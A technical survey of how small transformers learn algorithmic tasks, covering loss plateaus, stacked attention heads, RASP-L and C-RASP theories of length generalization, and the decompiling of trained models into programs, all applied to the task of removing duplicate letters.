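A model can make progress during the delay even while its loss barely falls. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer model to copy the first of 16 numbers and then add each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The model soon copied the first number correctly but mostly repeated itself in the rest of the answer. After about 50 training steps, about 80% of neighbouring outputs were equal. The loss then barely fell for a while, although attention was already shifting towards the right positions. Starting a new run with the attention weights and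 embeddings of a trained model removed the plateau. Starting with the trained MLP or embeddings instead did not remove the plateau.

### Learning a chain one head at a time

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Tiberiu Musat tested how intermediate rewards affect chained retrieval, in which the model applies induction $D$ times in a row, as in the $k$-hop task. Each input interleaves four chains. Musat trained models on two versions of the task, one where the target was only the last token of each chain and one where it also included every token along the way. Musat calls the second version an implicit curriculum because the model works on easy and hard retrievals at the same time.

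Without the intermediate tokens, all 64 models failed, even with $D = 3$. They had between one and eight layers, and a three-step chain needs only three heads in successive layers, so most were deep enough. Their final squared error was above 0.7. A model that answered every query with the average of the four possible final tokens would have an error of 0.75, so the models may have learned to find the ends of the chains but not which end belonged to which query.

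In every run with the intermediate tokens as targets, the error fell for the first token of the chain, then the second, and so on. To see which heads were responsible, Musat trained a 24-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs on four-step chains. It improved slowly for about the first 450 of its 800 passes through the training data. Then an induction head formed abruptly across layers 14 and 21 and retrieved the first token. A head in layer 22 soon reused it to retrieve the second. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later retrieved the third and fourth, with layer 24 lagging well behind.

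The order is easier to predict than the exact circuit. In three 12-layer models trained on three-step chains, the first useful head connected the two tokens of a pair, but the arrangement of the later heads varied between models. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough.

Models also do not always learn a multi-step task one step at a time. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) compares two tasks that both require up to four hops. In the number task, each hop needs additional heads that attend by position, and the model learned one hop, then two, three and four. In the letter task, every hop count relied on a head in layer 11 that attends by content. Once that head formed, the model learned all the hop counts at almost the same time.

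*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier example of a learned chain. Its model has MLPs as well as attention, with six layers and one head per layer. The model reads the shuffled connections of a 16-node tree, along with a goal and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. It wrote exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

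The model works backward from the goal. Its first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node. Each later layer can then climb one level by looking up the parent of the node it has reached. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level in question. Performance stayed close to normal on paths of up to five steps, one for each layer after the first. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If that isn't enough, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since the others are dead ends.

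This task's format may have helped training find the chain. The model writes the whole path, so each example contains a next-step problem at every distance from the goal, from the hardest at the root to the easiest just before the end. This resembles the mixture of short and long chains that Wang and colleagues recommend, but Brinkmann and colleagues did not test whether the mixture was necessary.

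### Composing the symmetries of a triangle

Brendan Long's 2026 post *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* describes several attempts to make a model compute one step in each layer. The first task was to follow a chain of sign flips, such as a = +1, b = −a, c = −b. The model quickly learned to solve these but didn't follow the chain step by step. Two minus signs cancel wherever they occur, so it only had to count the minus signs, which a single layer can do.

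Long therefore switched to a task in which order matters. The group D3 consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: three rotations, one of which changes nothing, and three reflections. Rotating and then reflecting generally gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating. A model can compose a sequence of symmetries from left to right, using a table of 36 entries to combine the result so far with the next symmetry. It could instead memorize the answer to every possible sequence, but for sequences of six symmetries this takes a table of $6^6 = 46{,}656$ entries.

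Whether the models learned the left-to-right algorithm depended on where the loss applied and on whether all layers shared the same weights:

| Loss | Separate weights in each layer | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| At every position | Never learned it | Did not learn it |
| On the answer only | Learned part of it, in the last three layers, in some runs | Usually learned it |
| On the answer first, then at every position | Learned it in some runs | – |

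The successful models with separate weights also needed training data that favored longer sequences. Sequences of one to six symmetries appeared in the ratio 1:4:9:16:25:36, so about 40% had the full length and the rest were easier. Models with shared weights didn't need this, presumably because a layer that has learned one step can repeat it. Models that had learned the algorithm kept it when training later applied the loss to every position. Long takes this as a sign that the solution is stable once learned, and that the difficulty is reaching it.

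Extra targets were essential in Musat's result, but those targets were the intermediate results themselves. In the D3 task, the extra targets were mostly the next symmetries in a random sequence, which no model can predict. Long suspects that leaving these positions out of the loss lets the model store intermediate results there.

Long used the logit lens to find out what the models had learned. This method applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which answer ranks highest at that point. In an eight-layer model trained on the answer first, the six successive results became visible in layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Long concludes that the model mostly takes one step at a time but combines two steps at the fifth result. The second result is also doubtful, because it appeared in the same layer as the first and with a probability of only 26%, when chance is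 17%.

A second model, trained with the loss at every position from the start, showed no intermediate results, and its final answer began to appear in layer 3. Long confirmed the difference with an ablation that erased the residual stream at the intermediate positions in the layer where the left-to-right algorithm would need it. With some exceptions, this destroyed the first model's accuracy but not the second's. Erasing it only in later layers harmed neither model.

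The tests show that the second model doesn't work from left to right, but they don't show that it memorized all 46,656 answers. Composition gives the same result however neighbouring symmetries are grouped, so a model can combine them in pairs and then combine the pairs. Six symmetries would take three layers, which fits the layer where the answer appeared. The logit lens could miss the combined pairs if the model stored them in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

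### Why the random seed matters

Two training runs with the same data and architecture can end differently because their weights start at different random values. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They compared ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Even models of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

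In each model the change was abrupt and coincided with new attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that succeeded and inserted them into the previous saved copy, which recovered most of the improvement. The two copies are usually 1,000 training steps apart, so the experiment shows what the model lacked shortly before the ability appeared, but it doesn't show what prevented the model from learning the task earlier.

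Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer models on a task with a known attention pattern. The input is a row of 16 bits, and each output bit says whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd. The models learned the output bits in sudden jumps, in an order that varied with the seed. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the models learned almost immediately. More heads also helped, even when each head had to be smaller, possibly because each head searches for a pattern separately. With 32 bits, the models had not solved most versions of the task after 10,000 training steps. The attention patterns in this task depend on fixed positions, and the researchers caution that patterns that depend on content, as in an induction head, may behave differently.

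Chance matters most when a model could learn any of several solutions. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained attention-only models in which several circuits could solve the same task. The starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of starting weights that led to each one. They also prove that, for a family of tasks in which only the relations between tokens matter, a model that starts out treating interchangeable tokens alike will continue to do so. Deduplication doesn't depend on which letters are used either. If the same reasoning applies, any division of the alphabet among heads, as in the counting model, must have grown out of small random differences at the start.

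The data also influence how attention heads specialize. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. At first, all heads attended to the most informative group. Later they specialized, and the model learned the remaining groups in order of importance. With more training data, it learned more of the groups.

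*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) reports a similar change in a one-layer attention-only model with two heads, which sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. After writing each number, the model attends to the next-larger number in the input. The two heads first copied overlapping ranges of numbers, then divided the range between them, which made the solution simpler by the paper's measure. When the numbers in the lists lay closer together, one head instead learned to suppress copying, so a minor feature of the data changed the final mechanism.

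### What this suggests for deduplication

None of these studies trained a model to remove duplicates, so what follows is inference. It assumes the earlier format, in which the model reads "b a b c a d", a marker, and the answer so far, then predicts the next letter.

The model should learn the first letter of the answer early in training, because it is always the first letter of the input, just as the first output in Gopalani and Hu's task was a copy of the first number. The tendency to repeat outputs should then raise the loss, because a deduplicated list never contains the same letter twice. This puts immediate pressure on the model to lower the logits of letters it has already written.

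The next-letter rule breaks down into habits that each help on their own. Suppose the alphabet has ten letters, the model has written "b a", and it guesses evenly among the letters it hasn't ruled out:

| What the model has learned | Letters still possible | Probability of c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All ten | 1/10 | 2.3 |
| Choose letters from the input | a, b, c, d | 1/4 | 1.4 |
| Also avoid letters already written | c, d | 1/2 | 0.7 |
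| Also prefer the earliest | c | 1 | 0 |

Each row lowers the loss even before the later ones are learned. For inputs of a fixed length, two heads in a single layer could even be enough, one to lower the logits of letters already written and one to favour early input letters. The rank program can't be learned gradually in this way, because its counts are of little use until another head retrieves letters by rank. Training should therefore find the next-letter rule more easily.

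If the task is only to mark repeats, the loss directly measures whether the marks are correct, and a single head with a BOS token can produce them. Even then, a model can use position as a shortcut, because later letters are more likely to be repeats. For ten random letters from an alphabet of ten, a model that marks the first seven as new and the last three as repeated gets 69% of the marks right on average without comparing any letters.

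For the full task, the strongest early alternative to a step-by-step algorithm is probably plain copying, because the answer is identical to the input up to the first repeat. If the input has six random letters from an alphabet of 26, 54% of sequences have no repeat, and a model that copies gets all of those right. With an alphabet of ten, the figure is 15%. A smaller alphabet makes this shortcut less effective but makes it easier to use a separate detector for each letter, because the model needs fewer detectors.

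A researcher could discourage both by using a large alphabet but drawing each sequence from only a few of its letters. If the alphabet has 100 letters and each sequence uses only four, every six-letter input contains a repeat, but separate detectors would have to cover all 100 letters. To encourage the rank program, the researcher could add each position's mark and rank as extra targets, as Musat did with the intermediate tokens. The model should then learn the marks first, the ranks second and correct retrieval last. Given what happened in the D3 task, the researcher should at first leave prediction of the random input letters out of the loss. The experiment would need many seeds, because a single run could easily produce a different solution.

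## What do RASP programs predict about which tasks a model can learn?

A RASP program for a task shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the trained model will work on inputs longer than any it saw in training (length generalization). Musat's chained retrieval task has a short program, but training on the final answers alone never found a solution. In deduplication, training easily finds the shortcut of marking late letters as repeats because of their position, but this shortcut fails on longer inputs.

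Whether a transformer can solve a task also depends on whether the same weights must work at every length. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* that for any fixed length, one can construct a transformer that copies all strings of that length. This doesn't help a model trained on short strings if longer ones need different weights.

### The RASP-L conjecture

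In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that short programs predict length generalization. According to their conjecture, a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- The task has a simple program in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP.
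- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails elsewhere.

The conjecture comes from the simple idea that a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou and colleagues find this idea plausible but don't claim that trained weights resemble the program.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could perform in principle but would struggle to learn. Ordinary values must be 8-bit whole numbers, so a model can memorize an operation on one value as a table of 256 entries. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. Position embeddings that support halving up to position 20 have no natural extension to position 50.

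The same restrictions apply to counts, because counting all the positions so far gives the current position, and unrestricted arithmetic on counts would therefore allow arithmetic on positions. RASP-L also forbids comparing the results of two separate counts. This rule is a little rough, since the paper's own program for finding the more common of two bits makes that comparison. Zhou and colleagues leave a full formal definition open.

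Tests of the conjecture used ordinary transformers with learned position embeddings. Training examples had every length up to a maximum, and random shifts ensured that all the position embeddings got some training. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Near perfect up to 150 |
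| Most frequent token | Yes | 10 | Median of 50% at 60 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy, two letters with repeats | None known | Various | Failure at 50 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | None known | Various | Chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

In the counting task, the model is given 2 and 5 and writes "2 3 4 5", so it only has to look up the successor of the number it has just written and know when to stop, without tallying anything. The most-frequent-token task is closer to the counting that deduplication needs. On parity, the models couldn't even fit the training data without extra help, whereas the conjecture assumes that training succeeds.

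The cases where Zhou and colleagues changed a task and predicted the effect are more persuasive. For parity, they labelled the input bits and had the model write the label of each 1 along with a running answer, so each step became a simple lookup. All models trained this way on up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate on 50 bits. For the task of finding the most frequent token, they added intermediate steps that look natural to a person but have no short RASP-L program, and generalization got worse.

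The addition experiments show that having a RASP-L program is not enough by itself for a model to generalize to longer inputs. Addition with the digits in normal order has a RASP-L program if the input labels each digit's place, but the program is long. Models trained on random sums didn't generalize to longer sums in which a carry runs through every digit, but they did after training on a balanced mix of short and long carries. The conjecture requires a simple program but doesn't specify how short it must be.

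*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) uses another approach for copying, parity and addition. Its models run the same layers as many times as the problem requires, so each pass only needs to carry out one short RASP-L program. They generalized better than the baselines.

### C-RASP and a formal guarantee

Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and RASP-L is too loosely defined to allow such a proof. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses C-RASP, a language whose programs count positions and compare counts at the same position. The programs can test which letter is at a position, combine tests with *and* and *not*, and add or subtract counts. An extended version of C-RASP can also look back a fixed distance or pick out positions in a repeating pattern, such as every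 second one.

The following program, a worked illustration, checks whether c is the third distinct letter of the input:

```
first(i)  := for some letter x:  x(i) and #[j ≤ i] x(j) ≤ 1
rank(i)   := #[j ≤ i] first(j)
answer(i) := #[j ≤ i] (c(j) and first(j) and rank(j) = 3) ≥ 1
```

The expression `#[j ≤ i]` counts positions up to the current one, and "for some letter x" stands for a separate test for each letter of the alphabet. In "b a b c a d", position 4 is a c with mark 1 and rank 3, so the answer is true from position 4 onward.

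The guarantee concerns an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner is given the correct output for every input of length up to $n/2$. From all transformers that have room for $n$ tokens and match those outputs, it chooses one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. The measure of simplicity penalizes layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights, and attention that depends on position alone. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that if a task has a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large $n$ the chosen transformer is correct on every input of length up to $n$.

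The proof works by elimination. Because a program solves the task, the learner never needs a transformer above a certain complexity, and only finitely many underlying algorithms are below that level. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

Some tasks, including parity, addition, copying arbitrary strings and the flip-flop task, provably have no C-RASP program, even in the extended version. The flip-flop task asks whether the last letter other than e was a b. An ordinary program needs only one bit of memory for this, but counting a's and b's doesn't show which came last. The proof for copying again uses a message from Alice to Bob. If the transformer obeys the restrictions on position, Alice can summarize the first half of the input in a message whose length grows only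 logarithmically with the input's length, which is too short to contain an arbitrary string.

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on inputs of length up to 150. Results on eight algorithmic tasks matched the theory. Of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize), 13 had a program. Models generalized on those 13 and failed on the other four.

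These experiments measure how models perform after they have fitted their training data, so they don't test whether training finds the algorithm. For most tasks, the reported accuracy is an average over five runs that had already reached 100% on the training lengths, with settings chosen for their accuracy on lengths 51 to 100. The theorem doesn't address this question either, because it assumes complete data and a perfect search instead of gradient descent.

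### Deciding which regular languages qualify

Until 2026, researchers had to determine case by case whether a language had a C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides this for any regular language. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the states of the language's automaton.

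A small change to a language can determine whether a C-RASP program exists for it. A program exists for strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not for strings made of "ab" and "aabb". In the first language, the b's lead by one only inside a "bbaa" block, once on a b in the first half and once on an a in the second. A program can tell the halves apart by comparing how many times each case has occurred. In the second language, an a that puts the a's ahead by one may begin either block, but only "aabb" returns to that lead on a b. Comparing the two counts therefore no longer shows which half of a block the string is in. Trained transformers generalize very differently on the two languages.

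Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested transformers without position embeddings on 125 languages. The models trained on strings of length up to 50 and had to report the automaton's state after every letter. On languages with a C-RASP program, they stayed almost perfect far beyond the training lengths, in tests up to length 500. On the other languages, accuracy soon collapsed. This is the strongest experimental support for C-RASP so far, but the results were selected in the same way as before. For each language, the researchers tried up to 1,000 random initializations to find five that fitted the training lengths perfectly, and their main figure shows the best of these.

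The result also applies to deduplication with a fixed alphabet. An automaton for this task only has to remember the list of distinct letters so far, such as "b a c". The list never shrinks, so the automaton never returns to a state it has left. Languages with such automata are called R-trivial, and all of them have C-RASP programs. Four letters need 65 states, one for each possible list. Ten letters need about 9.9 million, so a program that handles each letter separately is much more compact than the automaton.

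### How long must the training inputs be?

The guarantee is that some training length is sufficient, but it doesn't give that length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, found upper bounds on the length needed in simple cases. Their learner tries programs in order of increasing complexity and keeps the first one that fits all strings up to a given length. For C-RASP programs with one layer, the length needed grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. For a restricted class with two layers, the bound is a power of that constant, with an exponent that grows with the number of heads.

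Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program in general, once programs have two or more layers. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether a program accepts any string, by comparing it on all strings up to that length with a program that rejects everything. That is impossible, because C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers. A string's letter counts represent a possible solution, and the program accepts the string only if the equations hold. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such system of equations, whether it has a solution.

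This is a worst-case result, and deduplication with a fixed alphabet avoids it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also give a computable bound for a smaller class of programs, equivalent to transformers that round all numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. This class covers the R-trivial languages. But the bound grows exponentially with program size, and some programs need training strings that long, so it offers little practical guidance on whether to train on strings of 20 letters or 200.

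### Vocabularies that grow

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, so it treats "has this letter appeared before?" as a separate question for each letter. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, introduce C\*-RASP, which also covers vocabularies that are larger in testing than in training. It adds a single operation, which counts the earlier positions whose tokens match the current one. A program can also match nearby tokens, but it can't refer to a new token by name. With this operation, marks and ranks take three lines for any vocabulary:

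```
copies(i) := #[j ≤ i, token j = token i]
first(i)  := copies(i) ≤ 1
rank(i)   := #[j ≤ i] first(j)
```

Sarrof and colleagues prove a guarantee like the one for C-RASP, for a learner trained on limited lengths and a limited vocabulary. In theory, then, a model can learn to mark repeats among tokens that never occurred in training. During training, they shift token identities at random, much as earlier experiments shifted positions, so that the embeddings of the extra tokens also get some training.

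They tested the theory on checking plans, where a model reads a list of actions and decides whether each is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. Training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and test plans had up to 200. In two of the three domains, test plans also had more objects. In one version of a robot task, actions can make facts true but never false, so a fact is true if any earlier action made it true, just as a letter is a repeat if it appears at any earlier position. Models kept high accuracy on this version. Accuracy fell when actions could repeatedly add or remove the same ball color, because the model had to find the last action that changed anything. C\*-RASP can't solve the flip-flop task either.

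### Objections to counting as a single step

RASP and its variants represent counting as one simple operation, but a transformer must also convert the attention weight on BOS into a count. The guarantee for C\*-RASP relies on units that compute $1/x$ and units that jump sharply from 0 to 1, both of which ordinary MLPs only approximate. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a model can learn a sum that stays correct for totals larger than any in training. Huang, Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Chang and Bisk that found limits to how well transformers generalize when counting.

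C-RASP partly avoids this problem because it only compares counts at the same position, so averages are often enough. But some comparisons are much closer than others. In a random string of 500 bits, the numbers of 0s and 1s typically differ by about 22, or 4% of the length. Checking whether a letter has occurred once or twice requires detecting a difference of one, or 0.2%. So a model that can find the most common token may still be unable to mark first occurrences by averaging. The marking head with a BOS token doesn't have to detect such a small difference, as long as its scores are sharp enough.

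A more basic objection is that a short program may not be easy to find. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) acknowledges that a small transformer might find one by chance, but argues that a large transformer with random weights would probably mix many computations chaotically until one of them starts to improve its predictions. On this view, having a short RASP program probably doesn't make a task easy to learn, which is consistent with Musat's results on chained retrieval.

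### What this predicts for deduplication

These criteria give quite different predictions for the different versions of the task. The entries below are inferences from the published theorems, not from experiments on deduplication.

| Task | Fixed alphabet | Growing vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Mark repeats | C-RASP program exists | C\*-RASP program exists |
| Write each letter once, in order of first copies | C-RASP program exists | Ranks are possible, retrieval is unsettled |
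| Write each letter once, in order of last copies | No program with three or more letters | No program |
| Remove adjacent repeats and write the rest | No program with three or more letters | No program |

With a fixed alphabet, both ways of writing the list can be expressed in C-RASP. The rank program can check each combination of letter and rank separately, as in the example for the third letter. The next-letter rule can record which letter of each pair came first, then choose the unwritten letter that precedes all the other unwritten ones. Neither version needs position embeddings. But an alphabet of 100 letters would require thousands of separate checks, and if training favors simple solutions, it may take very long training inputs for the model to learn so large a program.

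When the vocabulary grows, retrieval is the difficult step. To find the letter with rank 3, a head has to compare a rank stored at an earlier position with the rank it needs now, and C\*-RASP has no operation that compares counts at different positions. Another program might avoid this comparison, so the theory doesn't predict whether a model can learn the task.

RASP-L does allow such a comparison if both numbers come from the same count. Suppose a start sign stands before the input and again before the answer, and a stop sign follows the input. The next program, another worked illustration, then uses library functions from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*:

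```
home = firsts(x, x)
rank = cumsum(home == indices(x))
here = index_select(rank, home)
next = index_select(x, firsts(rank, here + 1))
```

Here `home` is the position where each token first appeared, and `here` is the token's rank at that position. The last line finds the first position with the next rank and copies its token. If the model has just written `a`, the program finds that `a` was the second letter to appear and copies the third, `c`. After `d`, it reaches the stop sign. Under the conjecture, this program would count in favor of deduplication, but it chains more lookups than the programs for copying or sorting. The next-letter rule fits RASP-L less well because it needs the whole set of written letters in one value, and an 8-bit number can record only whether each of eight letters has been written.

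What a model learns also depends on its training data. If repeated letters always appeared within five positions of each other in training, a model could learn to check only the last five positions. This rule would fit every training example but fail when two copies were further apart.

Writing out the result is hard even when the task is only to remove adjacent repeats, which seems like the easiest version. If the input has no adjacent repeats, the model has to copy it unchanged, and the same letter can still appear in several places. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, identify this kind of copying as one of two main obstacles to length generalization, along with finding the last occurrence of something. One of their remedies is to place a unique label next to each item so the model can step from label to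 label even when letters repeat, though longer inputs need more labels.

The guarantees don't directly cover attention-only models, because the transformers in the proofs have MLPs. Attention heads can imitate an MLP, but these theorems don't imply that an attention-only model with a few heads would learn to do so.

The clearest test would compare keeping the first copy of each letter with keeping the last. For "b a b c a d", the answers are "b a c d" and "b c a d". Reversing both the input and the answer turns one task into the other, but the two should be very different for a causal transformer. If an input contains a and b and ends in a run of e's, the answer that keeps last copies starts with a when the last b came after the last a, and with b otherwise. A model that writes this first letter correctly has solved the flip-flop task. If C-RASP is a good guide, models could fit both tasks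 on short inputs, but only those that keep first copies should remain accurate on long ones.

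## Can a program be read out of a trained model?

A test on long inputs can show that a model has learned a general rule for deduplication, but not which rule, because the rank program and the next-letter rule give the same answers at every length. To find out which one it uses, a researcher could try to translate the model's weights back into a program, which Huang and colleagues call decompiling. Their method converts an ordinary trained transformer into a program in D-RASP, the RASP variant with softmax attention. It first rewrites the whole model as a program, which is usually far too long to read, and then removes the parts that don't affect the model's answers.

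### Rewriting the weights in tokens and positions

The individual numbers in a residual stream usually mean nothing to a reader. D-RASP replaces them with readable coordinates. The variable `token` has one entry per letter of the alphabet, with a 1 for the current letter and 0 for all others, and `pos` does the same for positions. If $t_i$ and $p_i$ are these two vectors at position $i$, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices, the residual stream before layer 1 is

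$$x_i = E\,t_i + P\,p_i$$

Substituting this into the formula for attention scores gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top A_1\, t_j + t_i^\top A_2\, p_j + p_i^\top A_3\, t_j + p_i^\top A_4\, p_j, \qquad A_1 = E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E$$

The other three matrices have $P$ in place of one or both $E$s. Each matrix is a table whose rows and columns correspond to letters or positions. A head that attends to copies of the current letter has large values on the diagonal of $A_1$, and a head that attends to the preceding position has large values just off the diagonal of $A_4$.

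Each term becomes a `select` line in the program. The head's output becomes two `aggregate` lines, one averaging the token vectors and the other the position vectors, with the same attention weights. If a head attends evenly to "b a b", the averaged token vector at position 3 is two thirds b and one third a. Later layers can use these averages as well as the original variables. The program absorbs each head's OV matrix into the tables that follow. An MLP becomes an element-wise function, and `project` lines turn variables into logits.

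Layer normalization hinders an exact translation because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on all the variables. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant, trained to change the model's outputs as little as possible. The remaining operations are linear and can go into the tables. They generally count the attempt as a failure if the modified model matches the original's answers on fewer than 90% of inputs. A model without layer normalization, such as the Bau Lab counting model, would not need this approximation.

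### From 16 million lines to three

The first version of the program grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer gives 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues provide a formula that explains these counts. The program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. Each of the four heads averages both, which adds eight variables, and giving all ten variables their own copies of the MLP adds ten more. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which comes to 16 million lines.

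Huang and colleagues avoid writing out all these lines by pruning in stages. They first prune connections between whole components, such as from one head's output to another head's keys. They then split the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune the pairs of variables in the `select` lines. To cut a connection, they usually replace what passes along it with a constant vector, which is the same for every input and position, so it carries no information.

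Training determines both the constants and which connections to keep. The loss is the difference between the pruned model's output probabilities and the original model's, plus a penalty for each connection kept. Changing the penalty produces programs of different lengths, and Huang and colleagues keep the shortest one that matches the original model's answer on at least 90% of inputs. If an answer has several tokens, every token must match.

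The last step replaces each remaining table, where possible, with a simple one from a library, such as "same token", "one position earlier" or "attend evenly". The library for MLPs includes a function that changes the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0. If no simple table works, the method pushes the entries towards zero and whole numbers to make the table easier to read. The library covered only 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs, so much of the interpretation still depends on a person studying heatmaps.

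### The programs for copying, counting and sorting

For copying a string without repeats, the extracted program has six lines. Leaving out its special rules for markers, it is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
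```

Suppose the model has read "b a c d" and a separator (SEP), and has written "b a":

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | BOS | b | a | c | d | SEP | b | a |
| `a1` (preceding token) | – | BOS | b | a | c | d | SEP | b |

Lines 1 and 2 store the preceding token at each position. At position 7, line 3 searches for a position where the stored token is `a` and finds position 3. Line 4 copies the `c` from there, and line 5 passes it to the output. A special rule makes `SEP` retrieve the first letter, and the bias in line 6 favours the end token when nothing else has a high score. The program is an induction head, which earlier RASP work had proposed for this task, so it fails when letters repeat.

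The final program's copying accuracy in tests is perfect to two decimal places, and its output matches the model's on 94% of inputs. These figures are hard to reconcile. The model is right on more than 99% of strings in every range of lengths, and each string has only one correct copy, so the program and the model should agree more often. Huang and colleagues may have measured the figures on different inputs.

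A model that copies strings backward has to avoid matching letters in its own answer. To continue "d c" with "a", it finds c in the input and retrieves the letter before it. But the c in the answer also matches, and the letter before that c is d. The extracted program avoids this error by storing preceding letters only up to SEP. After SEP, the first head attends to SEP itself, so positions in the answer don't store a misleading letter. A deduplicating model also has to treat the input and the answer differently.

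The program for finding the most frequent letter has three lines. It averages all the tokens, passes the averages directly to the logits, and applies a softmax. In "b a b", b has the larger share, so it gets the higher logit. The 56-line and the 16-million-line versions both reduce to this program.

For sorting, a single head attends to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it finds the smallest number, 4, at the SEP token, then moves to 9, 10 and 15 in turn. An MLP turns the mixture into a clear choice of one number. No number is larger than 15, so attention then spreads out, and the MLP produces the end token in response. Weiss and colleagues' program instead counts how many items come before each one and needs two layers. Writing one number at a time allows a shallower algorithm, as the next-letter rule does for deduplication.

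One training run produced two programs for copying strings in which single letters can repeat but pairs of neighbouring letters can't. At step 3,300, the program used two selectors to match the current letter and the one before it, then added the selectors' scores. After further training, the model's accuracy had barely changed, but the program now used an MLP to combine three letters into one variable and compared these variables.

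These models all had MLPs, but for five of the eight tasks where decompilation worked, at least one extracted program contains no element-wise function. The five tasks are both kinds of copying, copying backward, finding the most frequent bit, and finding the most frequent letter. In those programs, selecting and averaging are enough to reproduce the learned behaviour.

### Which models decompile?

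Huang and colleagues trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight tasks, at least one model generalized to the longer inputs, and models for all eight could be decompiled into programs. On parity, addition and copying strings with repeated letters, no model generalized or could be decompiled. They also trained models on 17 formal languages, where the model has to report which letters may come next. Models generalized on 14 of these languages, and models for nine of the 14 could be decompiled. On the other three languages, no model generalized or could be decompiled.

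The match between generalizing and decompiling is less exact across random seeds. For each of the eight successful tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their seed:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved bit strings, most frequent bit of each | 0 | 2 | 2 |
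| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated letters | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy backward, no repeated letters | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three models generalized but could not be decompiled, and at least three others could be decompiled but did not generalize. The table also shows how much success can depend on the random seed, as nine of the ten seeds failed at counting from one number to another. For the simplest tasks, all seeds led to the same program, even when the mechanism was in different heads.

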